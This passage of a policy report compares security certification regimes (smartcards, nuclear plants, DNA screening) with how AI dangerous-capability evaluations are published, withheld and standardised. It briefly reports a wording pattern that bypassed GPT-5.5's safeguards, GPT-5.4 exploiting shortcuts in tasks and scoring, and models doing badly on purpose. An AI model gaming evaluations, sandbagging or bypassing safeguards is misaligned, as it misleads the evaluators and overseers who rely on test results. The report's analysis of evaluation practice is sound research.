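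The document also outlines the kinds of attack that a laboratory must consider, including physical tampering and software attacks. It refers readers to the certification bodies for fuller descriptions and scored examples. The details are in a separate restricted catalogue, *Attack Methods for Smartcards and Similar Devices*. A bank can therefore understand the claims in a certificate, but it can't repeat the tests from the public text alone.

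### Scoring an invented attack

Evaluators give each attack on a smartcard two difficulty scores. The first is for working out the attack and writing instructions, and the second is for another person following those instructions on a different card. A higher total means a more difficult attack, and the card's rating depends on the easiest attack the evaluators find.

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to read a secret from a new bank card. The attack and its requirements are invented, but the point values are those ENISA published.

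| Factor | To work out the attack | Points | To repeat it | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month | 5 | Less than a week | 4 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the card | Sensitive design information | 4 | Nothing beyond the instructions | 0 |
| Access | 10 to 29 cards | 1 | 10 to 29 cards | 2 |
| Equipment | Specialised (€10,000 to €200,000) | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
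| Total | | 18 | | 12 |

The attack scores 30, so the card fails the strictest evaluations, which require resistance to attackers with "high" potential, meaning a score of at least 31. A score of 25 to 30 means that the card resists attackers with "moderate" potential.

The result depends on the evaluators' judgement. If they decided that only an expert could follow the instructions, they would give four points for expertise in the right-hand column instead of two, and the card would pass with 32. The developer can challenge the score before certification. If the developer, the laboratory and the certification body can't agree, the certification body decides.

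Evaluators also have to estimate some of the effort, and in many cases they estimate what the repeat attack would take instead of carrying it out in full. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip and says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months on attacks.

Four of this card's points come from the developer keeping its design secret. If the design leaked, the score would drop to 26 even though the chip hadn't changed. A developer can earn up to nine points for secrecy if only a few people have access to the information an attacker needs. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, this secrecy would earn no credit. The scheme requires auditors to check that the developer protects its most sensitive information, and showing that information to an authorised laboratory doesn't reduce the score.

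A card can also lose points as attack techniques become familiar. Evaluators initially count the time and skill needed to invent a technique. Certification bodies eventually set a date after which this work no longer counts, because an attacker could reuse a technique others had developed. An old certificate is therefore evidence of how well the card resisted the attacks known at the time, and a bank with cards in circulation for five years needs to know whether the score still holds.

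A further factor covers special samples, such as a card that a developer may lend the laboratory with some protections turned off so that the evaluators can find weak points faster. The evaluators then calculate one total for what they did with the special card and another for what an outsider would have to do without it, and they normally use the lower one. AI evaluators could do something similar if a developer lent them a model without its refusal training. They would score the effort needed to misuse the normal model separately, so that nobody mistook the special version for the one the public can use.

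### The experts behind the catalogue

The JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup (JHAS), an expert group, maintains the rating method and the catalogue. JIL is the Joint Interpretation Library, a collection of guidance from European government agencies that recognise each other's security certificates. According to Eurosmart's *JIL Hardware-related Attacks Subgroup*, the group is industry-led and Eurosmart, a trade association, runs it. Its members come from certification bodies, related certification schemes, laboratories, and product developers and users. Eurosmart names an employee of the chipmaker STMicroelectronics as a director.

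These members have knowledge that a committee of outsiders would lack. Chipmakers know which defences are practical, and laboratories know which attacks have worked recently. But developers also help set the scoring rules for their own products. Eurosmart's list does not include academic researchers or consumer groups as separate categories, although academics discover many attacks on chips.

Laboratories and manufacturers look for new attacks during evaluations, and the group can compare these with published research. It then sends proposed changes to the Joint Interpretation Working Group, a committee of government agencies. Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) credits agencies from France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK with an earlier version of the rating document. For EUCC, a group of EU national authorities must also endorse a revised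 version, and the European Commission must adopt it. The catalogue can change without all these steps, which is useful when an attack is new.

The group can teach the method without exposing anyone's product. In a talk on its behalf, Schröder presented scored examples based on theoretical chip designs with publicly known defences. An AI committee could use invented models and a harmless task, such as the yeast experiment, to teach trainee evaluators how to score a result without teaching them anything dangerous.

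Some schemes publish their whole catalogue of attacks. PSA Certified tests chips for internet-connected devices such as door locks and sensors, and PSA Certified (2024) explains that its document on attack methods describes the attacks in scope. Readers may share an updated version, GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), without restriction. The scheme mainly covers software attacks that someone could repeat on many devices, and its tests have a fixed time limit. It shows that certification doesn't always need a secret catalogue, though smartcard laboratories have a stronger case for restricting details because they face attackers with more time and better equipment.

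European law may soon rely more on the smartcard method. *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), a draft European standard for smartcard platforms, uses Common Criteria to support the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products. Smartcard developers can read the scoring rules and ask a certification body about the attacks, unlike Heinrich, the passenger stopped under the EU's secret list.

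### Joining the scheme as a laboratory

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum ITSEF Requirements for Security Evaluations of Smart cards and similar devices* (2020) explains how a laboratory gets a licence. The laboratory assesses itself and sends the certification body evidence about its staff, equipment and security. The certification body then visits, and its experts can question the laboratory's staff about each class of attack in the current catalogue. If the visit goes well, the laboratory carries out a pilot evaluation under the scheme's rules. It gets its licence only if the pilot succeeds, and the certification body reassesses it periodically.

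According to the requirements, the necessary skill takes years of relevant experience. A new laboratory struggles to get this experience without a licence and must own most of the equipment before it can earn money from evaluations. It also has to pass an examination based on a catalogue that isn't public.

Newcomers can join, but it can be hard even for a whole country. Japan needed government support and help from laboratories already taking part. Slides from AIST (2010), a Japanese research institute, said that Europe had a monopoly on this kind of evaluation and that European control of the criteria had created a large barrier for Japanese companies. Japan's industry ministry and its Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) helped to organise a Japanese group that could work with JHAS. IPA's *JISEC-Evaluation and Certification[Hardware]* reports that IPA trained at European laboratories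 and was helping to develop sample smartcards to test whether laboratories were competent.

### Do laboratories reach the same result?

A good check would be to give the same card to several laboratories and compare their scores before they talk to each other. Licensing doesn't include this. It shows that a laboratory has the right skills and equipment, but two skilled laboratories could still disagree about whether an attacker needs to be "proficient" or "expert".

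ANSSI organises annual challenges for French laboratories. In 2019, it gave all ten laboratories licensed under a simpler French scheme the same device, an encrypted storage drive whose design was already public. ANSSI and the laboratories described the exercise in *Inter-CESTI* (2020). Laboratories that specialised in software received mostly hardware tests, and hardware specialists tested more of the software. This was a good test of whether they could work outside their usual field, but because their assignments differed, it couldn't measure how often ten laboratories would give the same attack the same score.

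Laboratories can also agree and be wrong. In 2024, the researcher Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab reported a flaw in a cryptographic library from the chipmaker Infineon. By his count, it had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. The attack needed physical access to the device, so it didn't put every cardholder in immediate danger. The evaluations may not have been independent checks, because laboratories working from the same catalogue can miss the same attacks, as in the first section's model of missed flaws. The episode shows that a scheme needs outsiders who look for attacks without using the catalogue, but not that publishing the catalogue would have led to an earlier discovery.

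### The attackers a nuclear plant must stop

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells nuclear power plants what kind of attack they must be able to defeat, in a description called the design basis threat. An engineer designing a barrier has to know how large a bomb it must withstand, but if the figure were public, an attacker could bring a bigger bomb.

The NRC therefore publishes the general rule and restricts access to the details. Anyone can read that plants must prepare for well-trained attackers, help from an insider, vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bombs are in guidance available only to people who have passed a background check and have a need to know.

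The NRC asked for public comments before it revised the general rule in 2007. Critics wanted plants to defend against an attack by a large aircraft, but the NRC declined to require this. Campaigners challenged the decision in court and lost in 2009. They could argue about it because the categories of attack were public, but they couldn't have argued in the same way that the number of attackers was too low, because that number was restricted.

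In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC had updated the threat after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It found the process generally logical, but NRC staff had reduced some proposed threats after hearing from the nuclear industry. The auditors said this made it appear that the NRC had considered what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against, instead of relying only on an assessment of terrorists. The public couldn't have learned this from the rule, so the arrangement needed auditors who could see the restricted information and were free to publish criticism.

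The NRC checks plants with mock attacks, in which a team tries to reach vital equipment while NRC inspectors watch how the guards respond. In 2005, Congress required these exercises at least every three years. They test the whole defence, including whether guards react properly, which a paperwork review can't do. The NRC has published how many exercises took place and how many revealed inadequate protection, but it withholds details that would help a real attacker.

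The choice of testers caused a dispute in 2004, when the industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to provide the mock attackers. Wackenhut also guarded nearly half of the country's nuclear plants, so it would sometimes be testing its own employees. The NRC's inspectors still ran and judged the exercises, but Wackenhut had an interest in its own guards doing well. AI evaluation has a similar problem when a developer chooses and pays the people who try to make its model misbehave.

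### Screening orders for DNA

Scientists often order custom-made DNA from companies. A company can screen an order by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and by checking that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA. Wheeler (2024), in *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, reported that no country legally required sequence screening. Many large companies did it voluntarily.

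In 2024, ISO published ISO 20688-2, an international standard that covers screening. It is mainly about the production and quality of synthetic genes and other long pieces of DNA, but it also has general biosecurity requirements. Anyone can buy it. A company still has to choose screening software and decide how to handle unclear cases, so two companies could both follow the standard and make different decisions about the same order.

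The US government took a different approach in 2024, when it told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that had declared they followed its screening framework. Diggans (2025), in *Protecting DNA Data Storage*, reported that the government was rewriting the framework and might introduce independent verification. Buyers currently have little way of knowing whether two companies' declarations mean the same thing.

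A common test could help, and in November 2025 EBRC (2025), an engineering biology consortium, recommended starting with independent tests of sequence screening, because existing US definitions of dangerous sequences were good enough to measure basic performance. It also wanted measurable standards for the other parts of screening. NIST was developing a set of test data, and IBBIS, MITRE and SecureDNA were preparing to carry out assessments. IBBIS and SecureDNA also provide screening software, so they might have to judge rivals' products. As with AI test questions, the assessors could publish the types of sequence and the pass mark but keep the individual test orders secret.

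The threats may also change faster than the definitions. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that screening against lists is uneven across the industry and will probably miss AI-generated agents over time. A company could pass a test based on today's lists and still be poorly prepared for new designs. The *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, published by GEN, also asks companies to keep records of orders so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed.

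### Restricted data from a published study

In October 2025, *Science* published a study in which Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues found that AI tools for designing proteins could make dangerous sequences harder for DNA screening software to detect. Before publication, they privately told the software's makers and worked with them on improvements. They described the problem and the results in the article but withheld some data, computer code and details of the method.

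IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, controls access to this material. Researchers who need it for legitimate, relevant work can apply. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality promise. The material is in several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the most hazardous software, so permission to see one file doesn't give a researcher access to all of it.

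The restrictions have no single expiry date. As Microsoft describes the arrangement, IBBIS can release material when that becomes appropriate, and can pass responsibility to another trusted organisation if it can't continue. Microsoft also gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the work. These provisions matter because the material could still be dangerous after a research project ends, or even after the organisation holding it closes. They also suit lasting AI findings better than the short embargoes that software companies use.

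The arrangement depends heavily on IBBIS's judgement. An IBBIS employee co-wrote the study, so the organisation might have to decide whether to give the data to one of its critics. Wheeler and Diggans were also co-authors, which suggests that the field is small. Refusals would be easier to trust if applicants could appeal to someone who had no part in the study. Publishing the number of applications and refusals would also help, without revealing anything about the data.

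Tiered access limits data to people judged trustworthy, but it doesn't verify that the data are correct. An approved researcher can repeat the analysis and publish a general conclusion, but readers without access have to trust that researcher as well as the original authors. If the researcher and the authors disagree, IBBIS may need a third approved expert to examine the files.

Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, propose similar controls for AI tools, with stricter access for riskier ones. They point out that managed access also lets someone oversee how people use the tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares managed access with a proposal to restrict biological data. A tool may be easier to control than data if it stays on its owner's servers, because the owner can see how people use it and withdraw access, whereas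 people who have read a file keep what they learned.

### What AI evaluation would need

These schemes work best when people agree on the threat, trust the testers and know that the product on sale is close enough to the one tested, but AI evaluation is weak on all three.

| | Smartcards | Nuclear plants | DNA screening | Tests of dangerous AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed threat | A shared catalogue and point table | One official description of the attackers | Official definitions of dangerous sequences, which new designs may escape | Broad subjects such as biology and cyberattacks, but no common attacker or pass mark |
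| Trusted testers | Licensed laboratories | Government inspectors | Several organisations preparing to assess companies in late 2025 | No widely recognised licence |
| Stable product | A chip design can stay in use for years | Buildings and guard plans change fairly slowly | Software and sequence lists need regular updates | A model, its safeguards and its tools can change within weeks |

An AI committee might use the smartcard points to describe the threat, scoring a hazardous task first without a model and then with one. If the task normally needs an expert and the model lets a proficient person do it, the expertise score falls from five to two. A large drop in the total would mean that the model makes the task much easier.

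But ENISA's points come from a field in which laboratories can attack real chips and see how long it takes. Nobody should calibrate a biological scale with real attacks, so the committee would have to rely on harmless substitutes and expert opinion. Adding up the points also treats the barriers as interchangeable. A smartcard attacker may be able to replace skill with better equipment, but better equipment won't help someone who can't get an essential biological material.

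Even ordinary software doesn't fit the smartcard method perfectly. In May 2026, an expert group at GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, was rating attacks with the JHAS method. Its presentation listed a need for ratings that suit software attacks, ways to deal with flaws nobody can demonstrate, and a method of examining large amounts of code in limited time. AI evaluators have harder versions of these problems, since they can try a thousand prompts without success and still not know whether the next one would work.

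Evaluation results are harder to reuse when the product changes. Smartcard schemes can certify a chip, then let another laboratory test an application that runs on it. The chip's laboratory writes a restricted report on what to watch for, so the second laboratory doesn't have to repeat the whole evaluation. Retraining an AI model for a new purpose may change the abilities and refusals that evaluators tested. New evaluators could still use an earlier report to decide where to look, but they couldn't assume that the old results held.

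Licensing is the easiest of the three to start on, because a certification body can test laboratories without dangerous material. It could train several small models to have a harmless ability that they do not normally show, such as solving a particular kind of puzzle, and include one model without it. Each laboratory would have the same time and equipment to work out which models could solve the puzzle and how well. The certification body would know the answers, so it could check whether the laboratories were correct as well as whether they agreed.

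## What evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities publish and what they withhold

The largest AI developers publish results from their own safety tests, usually in a model report, also called a system card, released with a new model. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 covered a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons but didn't print any of the questions. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, pointed out that readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project, or how precise its answers had to be.

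Anthropic had good reasons to keep most of the questions private, but it could have clarified these points without helping an attacker. A developer can decide separately whether to publish each part of an evaluation.

### The parts of an evaluation

| Part | Who gains if it is public | What could go wrong | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model: who might attack, and how AI would help | Experts who can spot a missing danger | A detailed version shows attackers the most promising route | Public in outline |
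| Threshold: the result that would cause concern | Regulators, who can hold the developer to it | A developer can aim just below it | Public in words, less often as a number |
| Method: type of question, scoring, comparison group | Other evaluators, who can find mistakes | Usually very little | Partly public |
| Tasks | Experts who can judge their difficulty and relevance | Attackers learn from them, or models train on them | Often private in biology |
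| Answer key | Experts who can find wrong answers | Attackers get reliable instructions | Private if the tasks are |
| Elicitation: the effort to draw out a model's best performance | Readers who want to know what a low score means | Attackers copy the prompts and tools | Described in general terms |
| Raw outputs | Reviewers looking for cheating or scoring errors | A dangerous answer is itself a set of instructions | Sometimes shown to outside evaluators |
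| Scores | Anyone comparing models | Attackers learn which model to use, and rivals learn what is coming | Mostly public, often without error margins |
| Decision | Anyone asking whether the test made a difference | Mainly embarrassment for the developer | Conclusion public, reasons often thin |

The last column describes developers that publish detailed reports. Reed and colleagues found that some other companies had published either no report on their flagship model or too little information to compare.

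It is reasonable to publish a threat model only in outline, because a detailed one often needs highly sensitive information about attackers and specific ways to cause harm, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. A vague threshold is harder to justify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies on how well they defined the risk they would accept, and none reached 25%. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A developer could train its model to score just under a published threshold, but keeping the threshold private lets the developer change it after seeing the score.

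Some facts about elicitation are dangerous to publish, but others are harmless. One harmless fact is how much time and computing a model gets, which can greatly affect its score. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK government cyber test in which evaluators raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. A reader who saw only the low-budget score would underestimate the model, while publishing the budget would tell an attacker almost nothing.

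The prompts are more sensitive. The same British institute found a pattern of wording that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. In its account, OpenAI explains that the testers built software to repeat the pattern throughout a long conversation, but it doesn't print the pattern. Readers learn that the safeguards failed and roughly how much skill the attack took.

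Reading a model's raw outputs can overturn a result that looks sound from the scores alone. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of tasks an AI model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then read the outputs and found that the model had sometimes exploited shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. When METR excluded those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

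### Harmless substitutes and restricted tests

Evaluators can avoid some dangerous material by using proxy questions, which, like the yeast experiment, test similar knowledge or skill on a safer subject.

The best-known early example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Specialists wrote questions about knowledge close to what an attacker would need, then removed the most sensitive ones so that anyone could download the rest. Researchers could then compare models and test ways of removing hazardous knowledge from them.

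A public test such as WMDP can end up in training data, and a model that knows the facts may still be poor at giving practical advice. A developer could also remove the knowledge the questions cover but leave related knowledge that is more dangerous. Developers still used WMDP in 2025. Google DeepMind included the test's biology and chemistry questions in its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, published a paper about the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025 but restricts access to the full set of questions. The model has to identify what went wrong in a laboratory experiment by picking every correct statement from a list. Virologists averaged about 22% on questions chosen to match their specialities.

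Restricting a test like this keeps it away from the public, but the companies that train models have the best reason to use it. Under its 2026 principles for assessing models, SecureBio bars companies from training on any part of its tests. It also adds a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that makes leaked questions easier to find, unless someone copies a question without the string. When SecureBio runs a private test for a developer, it keeps the answers and reports only overall scores, so the developer can't work on individual questions.

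SecureBio also keeps a held-out set of test questions that it shares with no one, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the shared questions. Suppose a model gets 80% on 200 shared questions and 50% on 50 held-out ones of the same difficulty. A gap that large would almost never happen by chance, so the model has probably seen some of the shared questions. If it got 70% on the held-out questions, the evidence would be weak, since chance alone would produce a gap of at least ten points about one time in eight. A small held-out set is therefore better at detecting large leaks than small ones.

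Evaluators can contaminate their own test too. If they try a hundred prompts on the test questions and report the best result, they may have found a prompt that suits only those questions. The UK institute avoids this by using one set of tasks to develop its prompts and another to measure the model.

Giving developers only overall scores makes dangerous answers harder to fix. The UK institute wanted guarantees that companies wouldn't record its tests, but it also had to tell them enough to improve their safeguards. It said it still had to work out with companies how much information to share. One option is to tell the developer which type of request got past the safeguards, supply a few examples, and then retire those examples from the test.

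Companies usually run their private tests only on their own models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies give these tests to outside organisations, which would run them on more models and publish the results but not the questions. People could then compare companies on the same test, but a mistake in the answer key would distort every company's score.

### Who had seen FrontierMath

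A dispute in January 2025 over FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, showed why readers need to know who has access to a secret test. The problems pose no danger to the public. Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced the set in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems private so that models couldn't train on them.

On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems in the mathematics test FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved about 2%. On the same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper about the test. Few people noticed until January, when someone complained on the web forum LessWrong that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and that many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had confirmed to her that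 they didn't know OpenAI would have access that other companies lacked.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that its contract had prevented it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had made only a verbal promise not to train on them. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it finished its own evaluation. Epoch was also preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive.

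In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%. The public model differed from the one in the announcement, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and Epoch had changed the set of problems, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise. The episode still damaged trust in the test, even though its questions may have been good.

Epoch's secrecy was meant to protect its questions, and it did keep them from most people. But the contract also hid who had paid for the questions and who could read them. Epoch could have published those facts in November without revealing any of the problems. Under its principles, SecureBio discloses its funding and plans to tell readers which of its tests it keeps private, shares with collaborators or makes public.

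### A standard for reporting

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a common way to report tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. It isn't designed for experiments with volunteers or open-ended attempts to misuse a model, although many of the same details matter in reports on those.

The work began with a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of the authors, had written for analysing companies' test reports. The three lead authors expanded it separately, then combined their drafts. They asked 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society for comments. Five people used a near-final version to grade two real reports, and the authors then clarified the wording. Participation was by invitation, unlike at the IETF, though anyone can read the result for free.

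STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- Relevance to a threat: what kind of attacker and ability the test is about, which scores would settle the question, and a sample question with an answer.
- Construction and scoring: the number and format of the questions, how the authors checked the marking scheme, and who or what graded the answers.
- Elicitation: the exact model, the safeguards switched on during the test, and the techniques the evaluators used.
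- Performance: typical scores, error margins, and results under other conditions.
- Comparison: how well people did on the test and who they were, or why the evaluators didn't use a human comparison.
- Interpretation: the overall conclusion, what would have disproved it, how the next models might do, how long staff had to study the results before release, and any serious disagreement.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so no more than 23 normally apply to one test. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The details have to be in the model report itself, because readers shouldn't have to assemble the evidence themselves. For example, a company gets no credit for human scores that appear only in somebody else's paper.

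One of the sample texts in STREAM shows how a developer could commit in advance to how it will interpret a test result. In the example, novices score 60% on a multiple-choice test. A model that scores lower almost certainly lacks the ability being assessed, since the test is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is only slight evidence of danger and calls for more testing. If the developer registers this rule with an outsider before the test, it can't reinterpret an awkward result afterwards.

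The precision of a score also depends on the number of questions. If a model answers 20 of 33 questions correctly, it scores 61%, just over that threshold. But if the questions are a random sample of all those the evaluators could have asked, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 75%. With 200 correct out of 330, the interval would be about 55% to 66%. Readers need the number of questions to calculate this interval, and publishing it can't help anyone make a weapon.

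STREAM lets developers redact dangerous parts of a sample question. Its invented example shows that the model must describe how to modify a pathogen, including the laboratory steps and a way to check the result, and that the question is of average difficulty for the test. The example redacts the pathogen's name and about 600 words of instructions.

For other sensitive details, a developer can show the information to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. The developer then loses no points for leaving the details out. This is a sensible compromise, but it gives developers a lot of discretion, because they may use it whenever they reasonably believe that publication would be against the public interest. The statement's value also depends on what the body did. A statement that it received the questions is much weaker than one that it checked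 them and found the answer key sound.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could get full marks for an honest account of a very poor test. Its checklist also has no separate item on who paid for the questions or who had already seen them, so a report on a test with FrontierMath's problem could still score well.

### What three reports left out

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports came out in spring 2025 and were among the most detailed available. Two analysts graded most of the tests separately, all three authors settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

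Taken together, the companies' reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 combined criteria. No company met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. Individual tests met far fewer criteria than the reports did together. OpenAI's best-reported test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19.

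These reports came out before STREAM, so the figures are a baseline and don't show whether companies follow the standard. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti also helped write it, and another group might have graded more generously or given weight to different things.

The case studies are more persuasive than the totals. OpenAI had reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59% on VCT, which suggested no progress. It had used an early version that asked for one correct answer per question. When SecureBio later tested both models with its harder method, which requires every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden a real improvement. OpenAI disclosed the format, but SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so readers had little reason to think the format mattered.

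Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three tests and possibly level on the other three. Their comparison also had a flaw, because the experts took a harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) than the model did. Reed and colleagues disclose this in the caption, so other researchers can spot it.

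### Who decides what to cut

In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes how its members test models. The paper mentions many of the same items as STREAM, including the reasons for a threshold and the margin of error, but only as things a report "may include".

STREAM gives credit for stating whether a developer fixed its plan before a test. The forum accepts that fixing the plan can prevent people from adjusting the criteria to suit the results, but warns that it may sometimes be undesirable because evaluators often discover design flaws only once they start. A developer could satisfy both by publishing the original plan along with any changes and the reasons for them.

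According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outside evaluators can check a developer's work, test the model with their own methods or supply missing expertise. To repeat a test exactly, they need the prompts and scoring rules. The forum notes that exact repetition may be impossible if the techniques reveal sensitive information or company secrets. Evaluators can review the test's design instead, but that won't uncover a mistake in how the developer ran it. If a model report mentions an "external review", readers therefore need to know whether anyone repeated the test or only reviewed its design.

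OpenAI's 2026 playbook says evaluation reports should explain what claim the test supports, what the tasks measure, which model, which tools and how much computing power the evaluators used, and how they got the model to perform at its best. Reports should also describe checks for problems such as leaked questions, refusals and models that do badly on purpose. All this is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which leaves open who decides whether a concern justifies withholding information.

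OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside evaluators. One extract lets evaluators use their work in research but requires them to submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. It also treats the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators have published reports after such a review. Another extract exempts noncommercial research based on the public version of a model.

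If an evaluator needs OpenAI's permission to publish, its report may still be honest, but readers can't know what OpenAI would have refused. SecureBio's principles give developers less control. Developers see its reports in advance and can point out confidential business information for it to remove, but they can't have results removed for being unfavorable. SecureBio decides which biological details are too dangerous to publish, using an existing list or advice from academics, civil society and governments. If it removes anything, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

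SecureBio's principles are better for readers than OpenAI's published terms. If a developer asked the evaluator to remove a low safety score because the model was unreleased, the score would stay in the report under SecureBio's principles, but the evaluator would need approval to publish it under OpenAI's terms. However, SecureBio wrote its principles for itself, and a developer can always choose another evaluator. The principles would also fail if a contract gave the developer a veto, so SecureBio could strengthen them by publishing the relevant terms of each agreement, as OpenAI did with extracts from its own.

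### Do secret methods hide dangers or weak tests?

Some people worry that publishing test methods mainly helps those who want to misuse AI, while others suspect that developers withhold methods mainly to hide weak tests. Both can be right about different parts of an evaluation.

The worry about misuse is most convincing for answer keys, dangerous outputs and prompts that defeat safeguards, because an attacker could use any of these directly. It is hard to tell how often this happens. Attackers have no reason to say where they got an idea, so a lack of known cases is not very reassuring.

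Much of what the 2025 reports left out could not have helped an attacker, so fear of misuse can't explain why it was omitted. The reports on o3 and Opus 4 gave no confidence intervals for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), and Gemini's gave no human scores, even though the researchers behind several of the tests had published them. No report stated clearly what would have changed the company's conclusions.

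Companies may leave details out of these reports without meaning to hide bad tests. McCaslin and colleagues point out that staff often write the reports under severe time pressure, and a rushed author may forget a number. Regulators or journalists could check by asking for the missing details a month later. A company that had been in a hurry could supply them easily, but one that never compared its model with people would have to admit it.

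The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state explicitly which risk a test is for and what sort of user it represents. The UK AI Security Institute summarises the paper as arguing that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold hazardous datasets and ways around safeguards. This seems the right default. Developers should have to explain why if they leave out the number of questions, the human scores or the computing budget, or if they want to publish a working attack.

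Elicitation is the hardest part to divide between published and withheld material, because readers need to know that the evaluators tried hard but may not be able to see what they tried. A developer could also run the same software and general techniques on a harmless public test. If other teams get 70% from the model on that test and the developer gets only 40%, the model's low score on the secret biology test probably reflects poor technique. A good result on the public test would be weaker evidence that the secret test was done well, because the developer might have put less effort into the secret one.

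## Who is writing evaluation standards for advanced AI, and who may take part

About ten groups are writing, or plan to write, rules for testing advanced AI. Anyone with an email address can comment on some of the drafts, while one group doesn't publish the names of its members. Most of the groups work on methods and reporting, and leave the test questions to developers, government institutes and specialist evaluators.

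The table compares eight of them, roughly from the most open to the most closed.

| Group | Who may take part | What outsiders can read | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's zero drafts | Anyone can comment | Outlines, drafts and comments | Nobody by rule, though commenting takes time |
| SAFE, a proposed incident exchange | Anyone can comment or suggest changes | The proposal, but not the incident reports | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic aren't among the drafters it names |
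| EU Code of Practice | Appointed experts wrote it after hearing from over 1,000 participants | Three drafts and the final text, free | Meta, which refused to sign |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | National delegations and their experts | Finished standards, usually for a fee | Countries with no experts to send |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | European delegations and their experts | Later drafts, and finished standards, usually for a fee | Many campaign groups and small firms |
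| International network of AI institutes | Government institutes | Joint reports | China, which wasn't a founding member, and private evaluators |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that develop advanced models | Reports and briefs | Governments, evaluators and most small developers |
| NTI and Concordia AI's biology group | Invited evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US | Its rules and planned guidance, but not its membership list | Evaluators from everywhere else |

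### Drafts that anyone can comment on

NIST, the US agency that ran the AES competition, began a project in March 2025 to speed up AI standards and bring more people into the work. For each standard, NIST prepares a "zero draft", a text written before any standards committee starts work. Under the process NIST (2025) described, anyone could email comments on its outline for a draft about AI testing, and those comments would become part of the public record. After several rounds of revision, NIST would offer the text to a private standards organisation.

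The microbiologist in Nairobi could therefore tell NIST that a biology test should cover troubleshooting, without first persuading Kenya's standards body to appoint her. NIST could ignore her comment, but other people could read it. Once the text reached an ISO/IEC committee, she could no longer comment directly.

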